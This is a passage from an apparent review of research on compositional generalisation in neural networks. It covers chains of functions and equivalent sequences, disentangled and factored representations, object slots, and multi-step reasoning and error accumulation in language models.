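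The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but Redhardt and colleagues leave open whether training will find it. They first titled their paper *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The later title, which adds "can", describes the evidence better.

A linear probe could read the task's modules from the hidden activity of networks that generalised well. Across networks trained with different amounts of data, the probe's accuracy accounted for 94% to 100% of the variation in generalisation. Networks that failed to generalise had lost that information in their deeper layers, even when they received the plain list of strengths as input.

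Redhardt and colleagues found a weaker link between probe accuracy and success in four image generators, using prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". The probe's average accuracy on each type of prompt accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success. Some prompts may be harder, which would lower both accuracy and success, so these correlations don't establish that readable parts cause success.

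### More data or more varied data

Earlier attempts to solve the problem by scale had mixed results. *\*-CFQ* reported that extra training data kept helping on its question-translation tasks, but new combinations remained difficult at every training-set size tested. In 2022, Qiu and others tested larger pretrained models on similar tasks. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger models generally did no better than small ones after fine-tuning, or did worse. Larger models improved when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

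Variety in the data may explain some of these differences. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis and colleagues (2025) separately varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations included. They found that vision models generalised because the data was diverse, not because there was more of it. Wider coverage of combinations pushed the models towards representations that are the sum of one vector per concept, and the researchers proved that a few combinations are enough to generalise to new ones when representations have this form. Two widely used pretrained models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

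The share of possible combinations covered in training can be a misleading measure. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot practised commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and training always covered a third of the possible commands. The success rate on untrained commands was 85.1% with 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but only 29% with 4, 4 and 3. A third of the commands is 60 for the larger vocabulary and 16 for the smaller, so each verb occurs in an average of ten training commands in the first case and four in the second. A larger vocabulary gives the robot more to learn, but if the share is fixed, each word also appears in more combinations during training.

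These results help explain why ordinary networks failed with the drawings and succeeded with Redhardt's modules. A row and a column of a table are enough for a learner that already has the rule, but one without it needs many more combinations, enough to make the rule easier to learn than the exceptions.

### Sequences of functions

In Redhardt's tasks, the modules act side by side and the network only has to add them. In a computer program, each function works on the result of the one before. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply such sequences of functions to strings of letters. Direct models learned to give only the final string, while step-by-step models learned to write out each function's result.

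In one dataset, the six functions were random substitution tables, which replace each letter with another. Pruthi and colleagues trained models on 576 of the 720 possible sequences that use all six functions once, and tested them on the other 144. The direct models could apply the training sequences to unfamiliar strings, but they got 0% right on new sequences. The same happened with shorter sequences of every length, down to two functions. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect in all these tests, which makes sense because their training examples show the output of each function.

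The direct models didn't fail for lack of information, at least with two functions. Let P(b, a) be the table that results from applying *a* and then *b*. Then

P(b, a) = P(b, c) · P(d, c)⁻¹ · P(d, a),

where the table on the right applies first and ⁻¹ means running a table backwards. This is the café calculation again, with tables in place of prices. Training included 24 of the 30 possible pairs, so the three that the formula needs would usually be available. The models evidently learned each training pair as a table of its own. A transformer with four times as many layers showed the same pattern.

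### Different sequences with the same effect

Pruthi and colleagues' second dataset used six ordinary operations on strings, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and returning the most common letter. Direct models often did well on new sequences of these operations, especially long ones, apparently because many of the sequences do the same thing. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the letter first and then sorting that one letter.

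They call two sequences F and F′ composition equivalent if

F(x) = F′(x) for every input x under consideration.

The degree of shared equivalence, δ, is the fraction of test sequences that have an equivalent in the training data. A test sequence can therefore be a new list of functions but have the same overall effect as a training sequence.

When Pruthi and colleagues added a seventh function to the six substitution tables, an identity function that leaves the string unchanged, the accuracy of direct models rose from 0% to nearly 100%. Each ordering of the original six functions then has seven equivalent versions, one for each position of the identity. If a random 80% of the sequences are used for training, the chance that a test sequence has no equivalent in the training set is only about 0.2⁶, or 1 in 16,000.

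For the string operations, the researchers had to discover which sequences were equivalent. They ran every sequence on 1,000 random strings, linked any two that gave the same output for at least 1% of the strings, and treated each linked group as a class. They then varied how many classes the training and test sets shared. The table gives the accuracy of direct models on new sequences of six functions.

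| Equivalences shared with training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Accuracy rises steeply, but not in proportion. A shared class doesn't guarantee success, because some members agree on only a few strings and some classes are very small. With the substitution tables, a direct model needed four or five versions of a sequence before it could recognise the others. Gemma-3-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, showed the same dependence on shared equivalences after fine-tuning.

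A requirement of 1% agreement may be too weak to establish equivalence. When Pruthi and colleagues required 95% agreement instead, direct models scored 84% on test sequences that had no equivalent in training by that standard. This score need not reflect real generalisation, because two sequences that agree on 90% of strings now count as different, so a model could score 90% by copying the nearest sequence it knew. The score was 28% with a requirement of 50% agreement and 8% with 25%, both also below what copying could achieve.

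A more serious difficulty is that the classes differ in other ways. The 720 sequences fell into only 14 classes, and those shown in the paper differ in which functions come last. Separating the classes may therefore also have removed some endings from training, which could itself lower accuracy. The substitution tables give cleaner evidence because their split was random and no equivalents existed.

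### Functions in unfamiliar positions

The other factor that Pruthi and colleagues studied is module coverage, meaning how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in the test match those in training. If function *i* fills position *j* in a share pᵢⱼ of training sequences and a share qᵢⱼ of test sequences, the positional shift is

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log(qᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ),

where *k* is the length of the sequence. It is zero if the shares match. Suppose only two functions ever come first, each in half of the test sequences. If one came first in 10% of training sequences and the other in 90%, that position contributes 0.51, using natural logarithms. If one never came first in training, the shift is infinite. A second measure compares the frequencies of neighbouring pairs in the same way.

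Chang and others proposed a related "coverage principle" in 2025. Pruthi and colleagues say that it concerns new data within one fixed task, and that its equivalences are between inputs, whereas their own are between whole sequences of functions.

Pruthi and colleagues gradually increased the shift between training and test, so that functions common in a position during training became rare there in the test, and rare ones became common. Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model. So writing out the steps protects a model from a lack of equivalences but not from poor coverage. The model that writes out its steps also did poorly when sequences were much longer or shorter than in training, which shifts the positions too.

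At the strongest setting, skewing the positions also cut the number of distinct training sequences from 360 to 50. When the researchers compared networks trained on equal numbers of distinct sequences, the effect of the shift was smaller but still clear for the string operations, and almost unchanged for the substitution tables. Shifts in neighbouring pairs reduced performance less on the substitution tables, except when some pairs never occurred in training.

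Equivalences made poor coverage more harmful, apparently because they encourage shortcuts. Step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate ones on the string operations, but never on the substitution tables, which offer no such shortcuts.

### Equivalent programs in a coding benchmark

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether equivalences matter outside artificial data using LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with several human solutions to each. The model, Llama-3-8B, had to predict what a program would output. They chose nine problems with six solutions each and fine-tuned the model on solutions to none, five or all nine of them. For each problem they included, they used four of the six solutions. They kept the total amount of training data the same.

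The model's accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when the training data included other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model wasn't simply linking names to answers. The exceptions were a few problems on which the model improved without training on any of the solutions, possibly because it had already been trained on similar functions with other names.

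This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial tasks. Solutions to the same problem can differ greatly in structure and use different libraries, and the researchers could not control coverage, length or order. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains. They also assume that Llama had not already learned to predict program output, which they checked only by measuring its accuracy before fine-tuning.

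### Reinterpreting earlier successes

Many benchmarks call a combination new if that exact arrangement was absent from training. Pruthi and colleagues argue that it should count as new only if its overall effect differs from that of everything in training. By this standard, some reported successes of direct models shrink or disappear. In 2024, Ramesh and others reported limited success for direct models on substitution tables, while Pruthi and colleagues found none. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to sequences padded with functions that do nothing and to scores that included training sequences. A similar concern applies to the meta-learning episodes that reused old rules under new names.

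Equivalence cannot explain every success, though. SCAN has many equivalent commands, such as "walk after run" and "run and walk", but the network that scored 93% was trained on 4% of the language, so few of its test commands would have had an equivalent in the training data.

Redhardt's results are a stronger counterexample, because those tasks are defined so that different choices of modules have different effects. The networks were trained only on final outputs, as direct models are, and still succeeded on tasks with new effects. The conclusion that direct models cannot do this therefore seems to hold for the chains of functions that Pruthi and colleagues tested, but not for compositional tasks in general. This may be because a network can combine Redhardt's modules in a single addition, while a chain needs one operation after another. It may also be because Redhardt's tasks have similar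 outputs when they share most of their modules, so a nearly right solution still scores well, whereas one wrong table in a chain usually makes the whole string wrong.

### Coverage when combinations multiply

No dataset can include every combination, but in the café example 19 of the 100 prices were enough, and the fraction needed shrinks as the problem grows. In the world of 100,000 objects with five properties, an additive rule has 5 × 9 + 1 = 46 unknowns. Letting every pair of properties interact in an arbitrary way adds 10 × 81 = 810, and the total of 856 is still under 1% of the number of objects. The number of unknowns becomes unmanageable only if many properties interact at once, reaching 100,000, or one for every object, if all five can.

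A small share of the possible combinations can also be enough to link all the parts. In a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a random 1% of the cells has about a 92% chance of linking every row and column. Chains of functions are similar. Twenty functions make 20⁶ = 64 million sequences of six, but only 400 neighbouring pairs, and 80 well-chosen sequences would contain all of them. Showing each pair in every position would take at least 400 sequences.

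Whether pairs are enough depends on the learner. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, proved that a model that has correctly identified the modules can handle new combinations if each connection they need appeared somewhere in training. Their experiments with language models on string tasks suggest that the model must see functions used in combinations. When they left a function out of reinforcement learning, adding examples of the function by itself didn't restore performance, but adding combinations that used it did. The "jump" test in SCAN withholds this kind of example.

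These counts assume that someone knows the parts and can choose the examples. Redhardt and colleagues point out that the process that generates the combinations in real data is mostly unknown, so nobody can say which training set would cover it. Real data are also very uneven. A word that occurs in only ten sentences can appear in at most a few of the positions and contexts where someone might use it, however much other text there is.

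## Whether factored representations cause generalisation

Critics argue that networks do poorly on new combinations because their representations do not break into parts. If they are right, a network should do better when its representations are factored, meaning that one can change each independent property without changing the others. Researchers have tested this mostly on pictures of simple objects, because they can draw any combination of shape, colour, size and position and withhold any of them from training.

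### Learning to separate properties

Much of this work concerns disentangled representations, a strict kind of factored representation. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, define them as representations in which a single unit responds to changes in one property, such as lighting, and hardly responds to changes in the others. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) expressed the hope behind them, that a model with separate representations of the properties could handle combinations of their values absent from its training data.

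The usual tool is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains on pictures without labels for their properties. An encoder network takes in a picture and produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of a few units. The model samples a value for each unit from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and a decoder network reconstructs the picture from those values alone.

A popular variant, the β-VAE, is trained to maximise

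E[log p(x|z)] − β D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the picture and z is the list of unit values. The first term is high when the decoder redraws the picture accurately. The second is a penalty that grows as the bell curves for the picture, q(z|x), move away from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1, p(z). For a single unit, the penalty before multiplying by β is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A unit that always has mean 0 and spread 1 incurs no penalty but carries no information about the picture. A unit with mean 2 and spread 0.1 specifies a value precisely and incurs a penalty of 3.8. Raising β increases the weight of this penalty, so the trained model keeps only the information that most improves the picture.

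Burgess and colleagues trained VAEs with different values of β on pictures of a blurred blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE, which has β = 1, spread the position over four units, and a small change in one unit sometimes made the blob jump. With β = 150, the model used two units and the blob moved smoothly. In a second experiment, they gradually increased the information a simplified model could use to draw shapes. The model encoded position first, then size, shape and rotation in that order.

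One proposed explanation is that properties end up in separate units because some matter more than others to the accuracy of the picture, and so need more precision. The noise in each unit is independent, so the model can give two properties different precision only by putting them in different units. This explains why position separates from size better than it explains why horizontal position separates from vertical position, because horizontal and vertical position matter equally.

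A high β also makes the pictures worse. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, show why by splitting the average penalty into two parts:

I(x; z) + D_KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The penalty that β scales has two parts. The first limits how much information the units carry about the picture, which the decoder needs. The second encourages the units to be independent of one another. Raising β strengthens both parts.

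### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

Suppose two properties of a picture, *a* and *b*, are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. A model whose units hold these two mixtures can produce exactly the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as a model whose units hold *a* and *b*, so no one could tell from the pictures alone which model generated them. But in the model that holds the mixtures, changing either unit changes both properties.

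*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem is general. Whenever two or more independent properties generate the data, and their distribution has a density, infinitely many other sets of variables fit the data equally well while mixing every property into every variable. More pictures don't help, because the rival models all produce the same distribution of pictures. The theorem doesn't rule out disentangling in practice, since a learner may make assumptions that happen to suit the data, or receive labels or other extra information.

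Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six methods on seven datasets, with six settings per method and 50 random starts per setting. The random start and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They also did not find that better disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed to learn further tasks. However, they trained on all the combinations of factors, so their experiment provides little evidence about generalisation to new ones.

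### Withholding squares from half of the picture

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, withheld combinations systematically. One of their two datasets shows a white shape that varies in form, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They set three tests:

- In the easiest, they divided each property into three ranges, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and withheld one, consisting of ellipses within a certain range of sizes and rotations in one corner.
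- In a harder one, they withheld every square in the right half of the picture. Training still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- In the hardest, training included nothing at all in the right half. This tests extrapolation, because the model has no experience of the positions it would need to combine.

One study trained six models with different amounts of pressure to disentangle. All six could redraw the withheld pictures in the easiest of three tests, but none could in the other two. Models with more disentangled units did no better, though they failed differently. They tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen at that position, whereas the others tended to draw a blob in the right place.

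None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder that received the true values of the properties as input. It had a lower error score on the withheld pictures, but it still failed to draw the squares. A factored code is therefore not enough for this kind of generalisation.

Redrawing a picture may do little to make a network combine properties, so Montero and colleagues tried a task that does more. The model received two pictures and an instruction, such as to redraw the first with the shape from the second. The table gives the model's disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect, and its errors, where lower is better.

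| What training left out | Disentanglement | Error on training pictures | Error on withheld pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the properties | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Every picture with a certain pair of values | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Every picture with certain values of one property | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The task produced highly disentangled codes without extra pressure, and the model still failed the two harder tests.

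These experiments are stronger evidence that disentangling is not enough than that it never helps. Every model passed the easiest test and failed the others, so a moderate benefit would have been hard to detect. The two harder tests also withhold a large, continuous region, so a model cannot succeed by filling a small gap between similar pictures.

This difference in gap size may explain some of the more favourable results. Esmaeili, Wu and colleagues (2018) found in *Structured Disentangled Representations* that a disentangled model could redraw handwritten digits with features withheld from training, such as a thick 7, but Montero and colleagues point out that nobody checked whether an entangled model would have done as well. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that disentangled models gave sensible codes and pictures for combinations of size and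 viewing angle absent from training. Montero and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment in which a network recalled lists containing new words only when it had learned units that each responded to one letter.

Later tests mostly agree with Montero and colleagues. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested whether classifiers could identify shape and size from disentangled codes, and on withheld combinations they often did no better than guessing. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) describes a study in which 17 learning methods had moderate success on artificial pictures and much less on realistic ones. The encoder can also be at fault. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a model that separates properties on familiar pictures may stop separating them when the pictures change.

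### How later layers mix the parts again

The decoder that received the true values is the most puzzling case, because its input was already factored. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar failure in a simpler task. A network receives separate codes for *x* and *y* and must draw a blurred spot at that position in an N × N picture. Training includes every value of *x* and every value of *y*, but no spot in a large square region in the middle.

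When they asked for a spot in the withheld region, the networks drew several. The output was roughly a sum of pictures from training, some with the right *x* and some with the right *y*. Liang and colleagues describe the similarity between two positions, as the network treats them, with the formula

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ,

where κₓ is 1 if the *x* values match and 0 if they don't, and likewise for κᵧ. K is 1 if either coordinate matches. The network needed κₓκᵧ, which is 1 only if both do.

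They also measured how separate the two coordinates stayed inside the network. A layer scores 1 if moving the spot sideways and moving it upwards change the layer's activity in perpendicular directions. The score fell gradually from layer to layer. That alone need not cause harm, since later layers can undo regular mixing, but the pictures show that they did not undo it here.

Two changes fixed the problem. One gave each value of *x* and *y* its own N × N pattern and penalised complicated patterns. The patterns then became stripes, and the network could draw spots in the withheld region. Without the penalty, the same design had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on withheld ones.

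The other change kept the same design and added pictures of single vertical and horizontal stripes to the training data. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross in the withheld region, and one trained on stripes and some spots drew a proper spot. In the string tasks that Kong and colleagues studied, by contrast, extra examples of a function by itself did not help.

The amount of training data needed also grew more slowly with stripes. To put the spot in the right place 90% of the time, networks trained only on spots needed a number of pictures roughly proportional to N³, while those trained with stripes needed a number proportional to N. Making the picture eight times as wide would therefore require about 512 times as much data without stripes and eight times as much with them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy task, and both fixes relied on researchers knowing what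 the parts were.

A different decoder can also make the task much easier. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) trained VAEs on pictures of circles that never appeared in the middle. Their decoder copies the code to every location and adds that location's coordinates, much as the Picbreeder networks took a pixel's coordinates as input. The code learned with this decoder extended almost perfectly into the withheld region, while the code learned with an ordinary decoder was highly entangled. Given the coordinates, the decoder can apply one rule across the whole picture, comparing each pixel's location with the circle's. The advantage is specific to position, and the design offers no similar shortcut for new combinations of, say, colour and shape.

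### Tensor product layers and module networks

The spot task also illustrates what a tensor product layer can do. If the spot is a round bell curve of width *s*, the brightness of the pixel at (i, j) is

exp(−(i − x)²/2s²) × exp(−(j − y)²/2s²).

The picture is thus the tensor product of a horizontal profile and a vertical one. With 32 profiles of each kind, a layer that multiplies one vector by another could draw a spot at any of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions in a small picture. If the layer could only add them, it would draw a cross instead, because each profile alone produces a stripe.

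In language, the layer would multiply fillers by roles, which preserves the parts but does not make the rest of the network reuse what it has learned about them. Suppose "hedgehog" has appeared only as a subject in training, as in COGS. If the layer uses the same filler vector for both roles, unbinding "hedgehog" as an object gives the same vector as unbinding it as a subject. The next layer can then handle the new sentence if it processes subjects and objects with the same weights, but if it has separate weights for objects, training has never adjusted them for "hedgehog".

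Neural module networks instead contain a small network for each operation, such as finding red things or comparing positions, and connect these networks differently for each question. Wiedemer and colleagues' drawing network has a simple, related design, and it handled new combinations far better than an ordinary network.

Training does not always divide a task among modules as the designer intended. If two modules only ever appear together in training and the network adds their outputs, part of one module's function can move to the other without changing any answer, just as costs could shift between drinks and snacks in the café example. The error shows up only when a new task combines one of them with a different module. Using separate modules does not in itself help to rule this out, but connected support, the condition that Schug and colleagues identified, does.

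### Slots for objects

Object slots are meant to give each object in a picture its own vector, with every vector in the same format. *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025, revised 2026) tested a published slot model on pictures with one coloured object on a black canvas. The network had to move the object six pixels to the left or up. Position and size varied freely, while shape, colour and action had two values each, giving eight combinations.

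Training covered four of the eight combinations. Red squares, blue squares and red crosses moved up, and red squares also moved left. An additive rule would have 1 + 3 = 4 unknowns, as in the café example, so four combinations are the minimum needed to determine it. Three of the other combinations, such as a blue square moving left, differ from some training combination in only one property. The last, a blue cross moving left, differs from every training combination in at least two.

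An answer counted only if every pixel was right. The slot model got 77% of familiar combinations right, about 1% of combinations with one difference, and none with two. A transformer without slots got about 40% right with one difference, but also none with two. In a second version of the task, where objects rotated by 90 or 180 degrees, the slot model got 74% of familiar combinations right and none of the new ones.

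One slot was meant for the canvas, one for the white surround and one for the object, but the object's slot usually included many pixels from outside the object and sometimes missed part of it. The model also gave more wrong answers for the action that was rarer in training.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the slot model. The other networks received the action directly, while the slot model had to infer it from two example pairs. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis kept the slot model's published settings instead of tuning them for this task, and the model had not fully learned even the familiar combinations. One model is too few to judge a whole class of designs. Still, the result shows that providing a place for each object does not guarantee that the object ends up there or that the network can combine it with a new action.

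### Good scores without the expected parts

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also built a network that produces its answer by copying whole rows and then whole columns of the input. It solved 100% of the moving tasks at every distance from the training data. On the rotation tasks, it solved only part of the first set of new combinations, because rotating an object by 90 degrees generally takes more than rearranging whole rows and columns.

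Because the network works by copying, they could trace each output pixel to its source. The network had learned to shift background pixels along with the object, rather than pick out the object and leave the canvas alone. This is invisible when the background is uniformly black. They conclude that a network can score almost perfectly on new combinations without compositional features, and that success on the moving task came from the structure they had built in.

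The experiment supports the second conclusion better than the first. "Shift everything left" is a reusable operation that works for any shape and colour, so the network has separated the action from the picture's content. It lacks a representation of the object as distinct from the canvas. That would matter if the task had two objects and only one had to move, but this design could not generally solve such a task whatever it learned.

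### Compositional encodings without compositional behaviour

Structured representations may not be enough for generalisation. DISCOVER found reusable parts in a wide range of networks, yet networks often fail on benchmarks such as COGS. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for combinations it has already processed.

Their illustration is word2vec, the method behind the "king" and "queen" example. It is a lookup table with a separate vector for each word, and nothing in its design requires related words to have related vectors. Only training moves the vectors into positions where such sums work. If "queen" had never appeared in the training data, its vector would not have moved to the right place. Someone who examined only the trained words would still find a regular structure, but that structure would not help with the missing word.

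McCoy and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment and leave it to others to find out whether it applies to more complex networks. It may not apply to transformers, because a transformer is not a table of word-role pairs. When it processes "hedgehog" as an object for the first time, it computes a vector from the same word vector and weights that it uses elsewhere. That vector may be wrong, but training has already shaped the parameters that produce it. The tests with withheld pairs don't show whether the thought experiment applies, because those pairs were new to DISCOVER but not to the networks it imitated.

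A direct test would withhold the pair "hedgehog as object" from the network's own training. Researchers could fit DISCOVER to the familiar pairs, predict the vector for the withheld pair, and compare it with the vector the network produces. If the two differ, and replacing the network's vector with the predicted one corrects the answer, McCoy and colleagues' explanation is right for that case. If the network's vector is already correct and the answer is still wrong, the fault is in later layers, as it was in the networks that drew spots.

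The evidence from language models doesn't yet distinguish these possibilities. In Dhar and colleagues' tests on adjectives and nouns, the information in the models' vectors stayed fairly stable across versions and was usually strongest in the middle layers, but the models' answers varied widely. On the test with "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", accuracy fell from 77% for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to 45% for one with 9 billion. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not edit the vectors to see whether the answers depended on them.

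### Built-in structure or more data

Many researchers doubt that structure needs to be built in, because general methods with more data tend to overtake specialised designs. Several results support them. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, plain networks learned to combine modules once they had enough varied tasks. Pretraining on ordinary text rivalled the specialised designs on SCAN and beat them on CFQ. McCoy and colleagues found role-filler structure in language models, though nobody had designed it in. Building structure in also carries a risk. The network that copied rows and columns moved objects perfectly because of a built-in assumption, but that assumption was a handicap when it had to rotate them.

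This is a good reply to the claim that designers must supply the parts, but it does not show that the parts are unimportant. General networks may succeed by learning those parts, as their vectors suggest. McCoy and colleagues make this argument about symbols, and add that the structure may emerge only because people, who already use symbols, wrote the training text.

The type of data also matters. Locatello and colleagues' theorem holds for any number of unlabelled pictures, so a learner cannot identify the properties behind them just by receiving more. Text is different because it contains words for many of those properties, and the word "red" in a caption gives a learner information that the picture alone does not. Liang and colleagues' stripes were likewise more useful than additional spots because they showed each coordinate separately.

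Built-in structure helps most clearly when data is scarce. McCoy and colleagues think that learning from a human amount of experience might require some predisposition towards symbols. A network may not need one if its developer can collect another trillion words. When a task has only a few hundred examples, a design that reduces the data required from N³ to N can determine whether a network learns the task at all, provided that someone has correctly guessed the task's structure.

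## Composing several steps in language models

A language model can combine several steps within one pass through the network and output only the answer, or it can write down each intermediate result and read it back. Suppose someone asks for the telephone code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born. To answer immediately, the model has to identify Mexico in its earlier layers and use it in later ones to get +52. If it first writes "Frida Kahlo was born in Mexico", it only has to look up one fact at a time.

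A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence in a single pass. Writing out the steps, known as chain of thought, gets around this limit because the model makes a new pass for each piece of text it produces, and each pass can use the text already written. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with substitution tables, models got nearly all new chains of functions right with chain of thought and failed without it.

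### Chaining facts in one pass

In 2022, Ofir Press and others measured how often language models can state two facts but fail to combine them. They asked questions that required two facts unlikely to have appeared together in the training text, and also asked for each fact separately. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both facts right. If a model gets both facts right for 500 questions and answers 300 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 200/500, or 40%.

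The gap was about 40% for the GPT-3 models of the time, and it didn't shrink as the models grew. Larger models recalled more facts, but their ability to combine them improved more slowly. Having the model write out and answer the intermediate question narrowed the gap.

To study the cause, Wang and others trained transformers on artificial facts and continued long after the networks had fitted their training data. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) compares two tasks that each need two facts. One requires the network to chain the facts, as in the Kahlo question, and the other requires it to compare them, for example to say which of two people is older. The hardest test used facts that the network had learned individually but never combined with others in training. The network failed this test on the chaining task and passed it on the comparison task only after very long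 training.

The proposed explanation depends on where the network stores its facts. It can look up two ages at the same time, in the same layers. In a chain, it has to find the country before it can look up the telephone code, so the second fact has to be available in later layers. Learning a fact by itself doesn't store it there. The problem is similar to the "hedgehog" example in COGS, where a network had learned a word in one position but hadn't been trained on it in another. This explanation counts against the claim that transformers can't combine facts at all.

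If this explanation is right, a transformer that uses the same weights at every depth should do better, because both look-ups can draw on the same stored facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that earlier work found such transformers can answer unseen chains after long training. But when the paper tested one on new facts, it generalised less well than expected. The paper also found that long training and the circuit thought to explain the success could occur separately.

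Pretrained models have a related problem with timing. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) summarises studies in which a model's success depended on when it computed each step. A model that identifies Mexico too late has too few layers left to find the code.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested longer calculations. They drew each problem as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results. For 7 × 49, these include 7 × 9 = 63, the 3 to write down, the 6 to carry, and 7 × 4 + 6 = 34. The length of the longest path through the graph measures how many steps must be done one after another.

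They used three kinds of problem: multiplying numbers of up to five digits, working out from clues which person and pet belong in each house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two neighbours. From the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4, because their total of 7 is more than 5.

ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%, but accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every step. They also trained it on multiplication for far longer than it needed to fit the data, and saw no improvement on larger problems. This extra training cost $50,000 for plain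 answers and $40,000 for answers with the steps written out.

They concluded that the models were matching pieces of familiar calculations instead of applying a general method. One piece of evidence was that wrong answers often had some correct digits. To predict which digits a model could get by a shortcut, they measured

[H(Y) − H(Y|X)] / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left once some input digits X are known. The measure is 1 if X settles Y completely and 0 if X is no help. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 123 × 456 must end in 8 because 3 × 6 = 18. The models learned this pattern, and they also learned to estimate the first digits.

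A correct last digit is weak evidence of a shortcut, since the schoolbook method also starts by multiplying the last digits. A correct first digit in an otherwise wrong answer is stronger evidence, because the schoolbook method produces that digit last. The failures on larger problems are also hard to interpret, because larger problems need longer answers, and transformers may fail on those for position-related reasons, as they did on SCAN's length split.

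These scores are out of date. The models date from early 2023, before it was common to train models to reason at length in writing, and a current model that can run code doesn't need to do the multiplication itself. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that models can now solve tasks beyond human ability but are still unreliable at combining familiar solutions into new ones.

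Controlled tests from 2026 support the second half of that statement, but mostly for small open models. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B operations on data structures, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. Accuracy fell much faster as the number of operations grew than as the input to a single operation grew. In the hardest task, the model had to build a tree by working out separate branches and then merging them. It could do each step almost perfectly, but its accuracy on whole trees soon dropped to near zero.

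Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, trained LLaMA3-8B to transform sentences, for example by making them passive and then turning them into questions. The model did poorly on new pairs of transformations, but did better when the researchers supplied the result of the first transformation. They had only about 500 examples of each pair, so the training data may have been too small for a firm conclusion.

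### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also argued from theory that errors accumulate exponentially. If each step is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the result, the chance that the result is correct after *n* steps is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
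| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that seems almost perfect on single steps can therefore be useless for long tasks. The same table also shows that small gains in single-step accuracy matter, since cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps.

The calculation's main flaw is that it assumes errors are never corrected, although many can be found and fixed. To check that 123 × 456 = 56,088, one can divide each number by 9 and compare the remainders. Both 123 and 456 leave 6, and 6 × 6 = 36 leaves 0, so the product should also leave 0, as 56,088 does. A random wrong answer would pass this check one time in nine.

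Suppose a model gets 99% of its steps right, and a check catches eight in nine of its errors and never rejects a correct step. If the model redoes every step that fails the check, about 0.11% of the accepted steps will be wrong. The chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is then 89%, compared with 37% without the check, although the model still gets only 99% of its attempts right.

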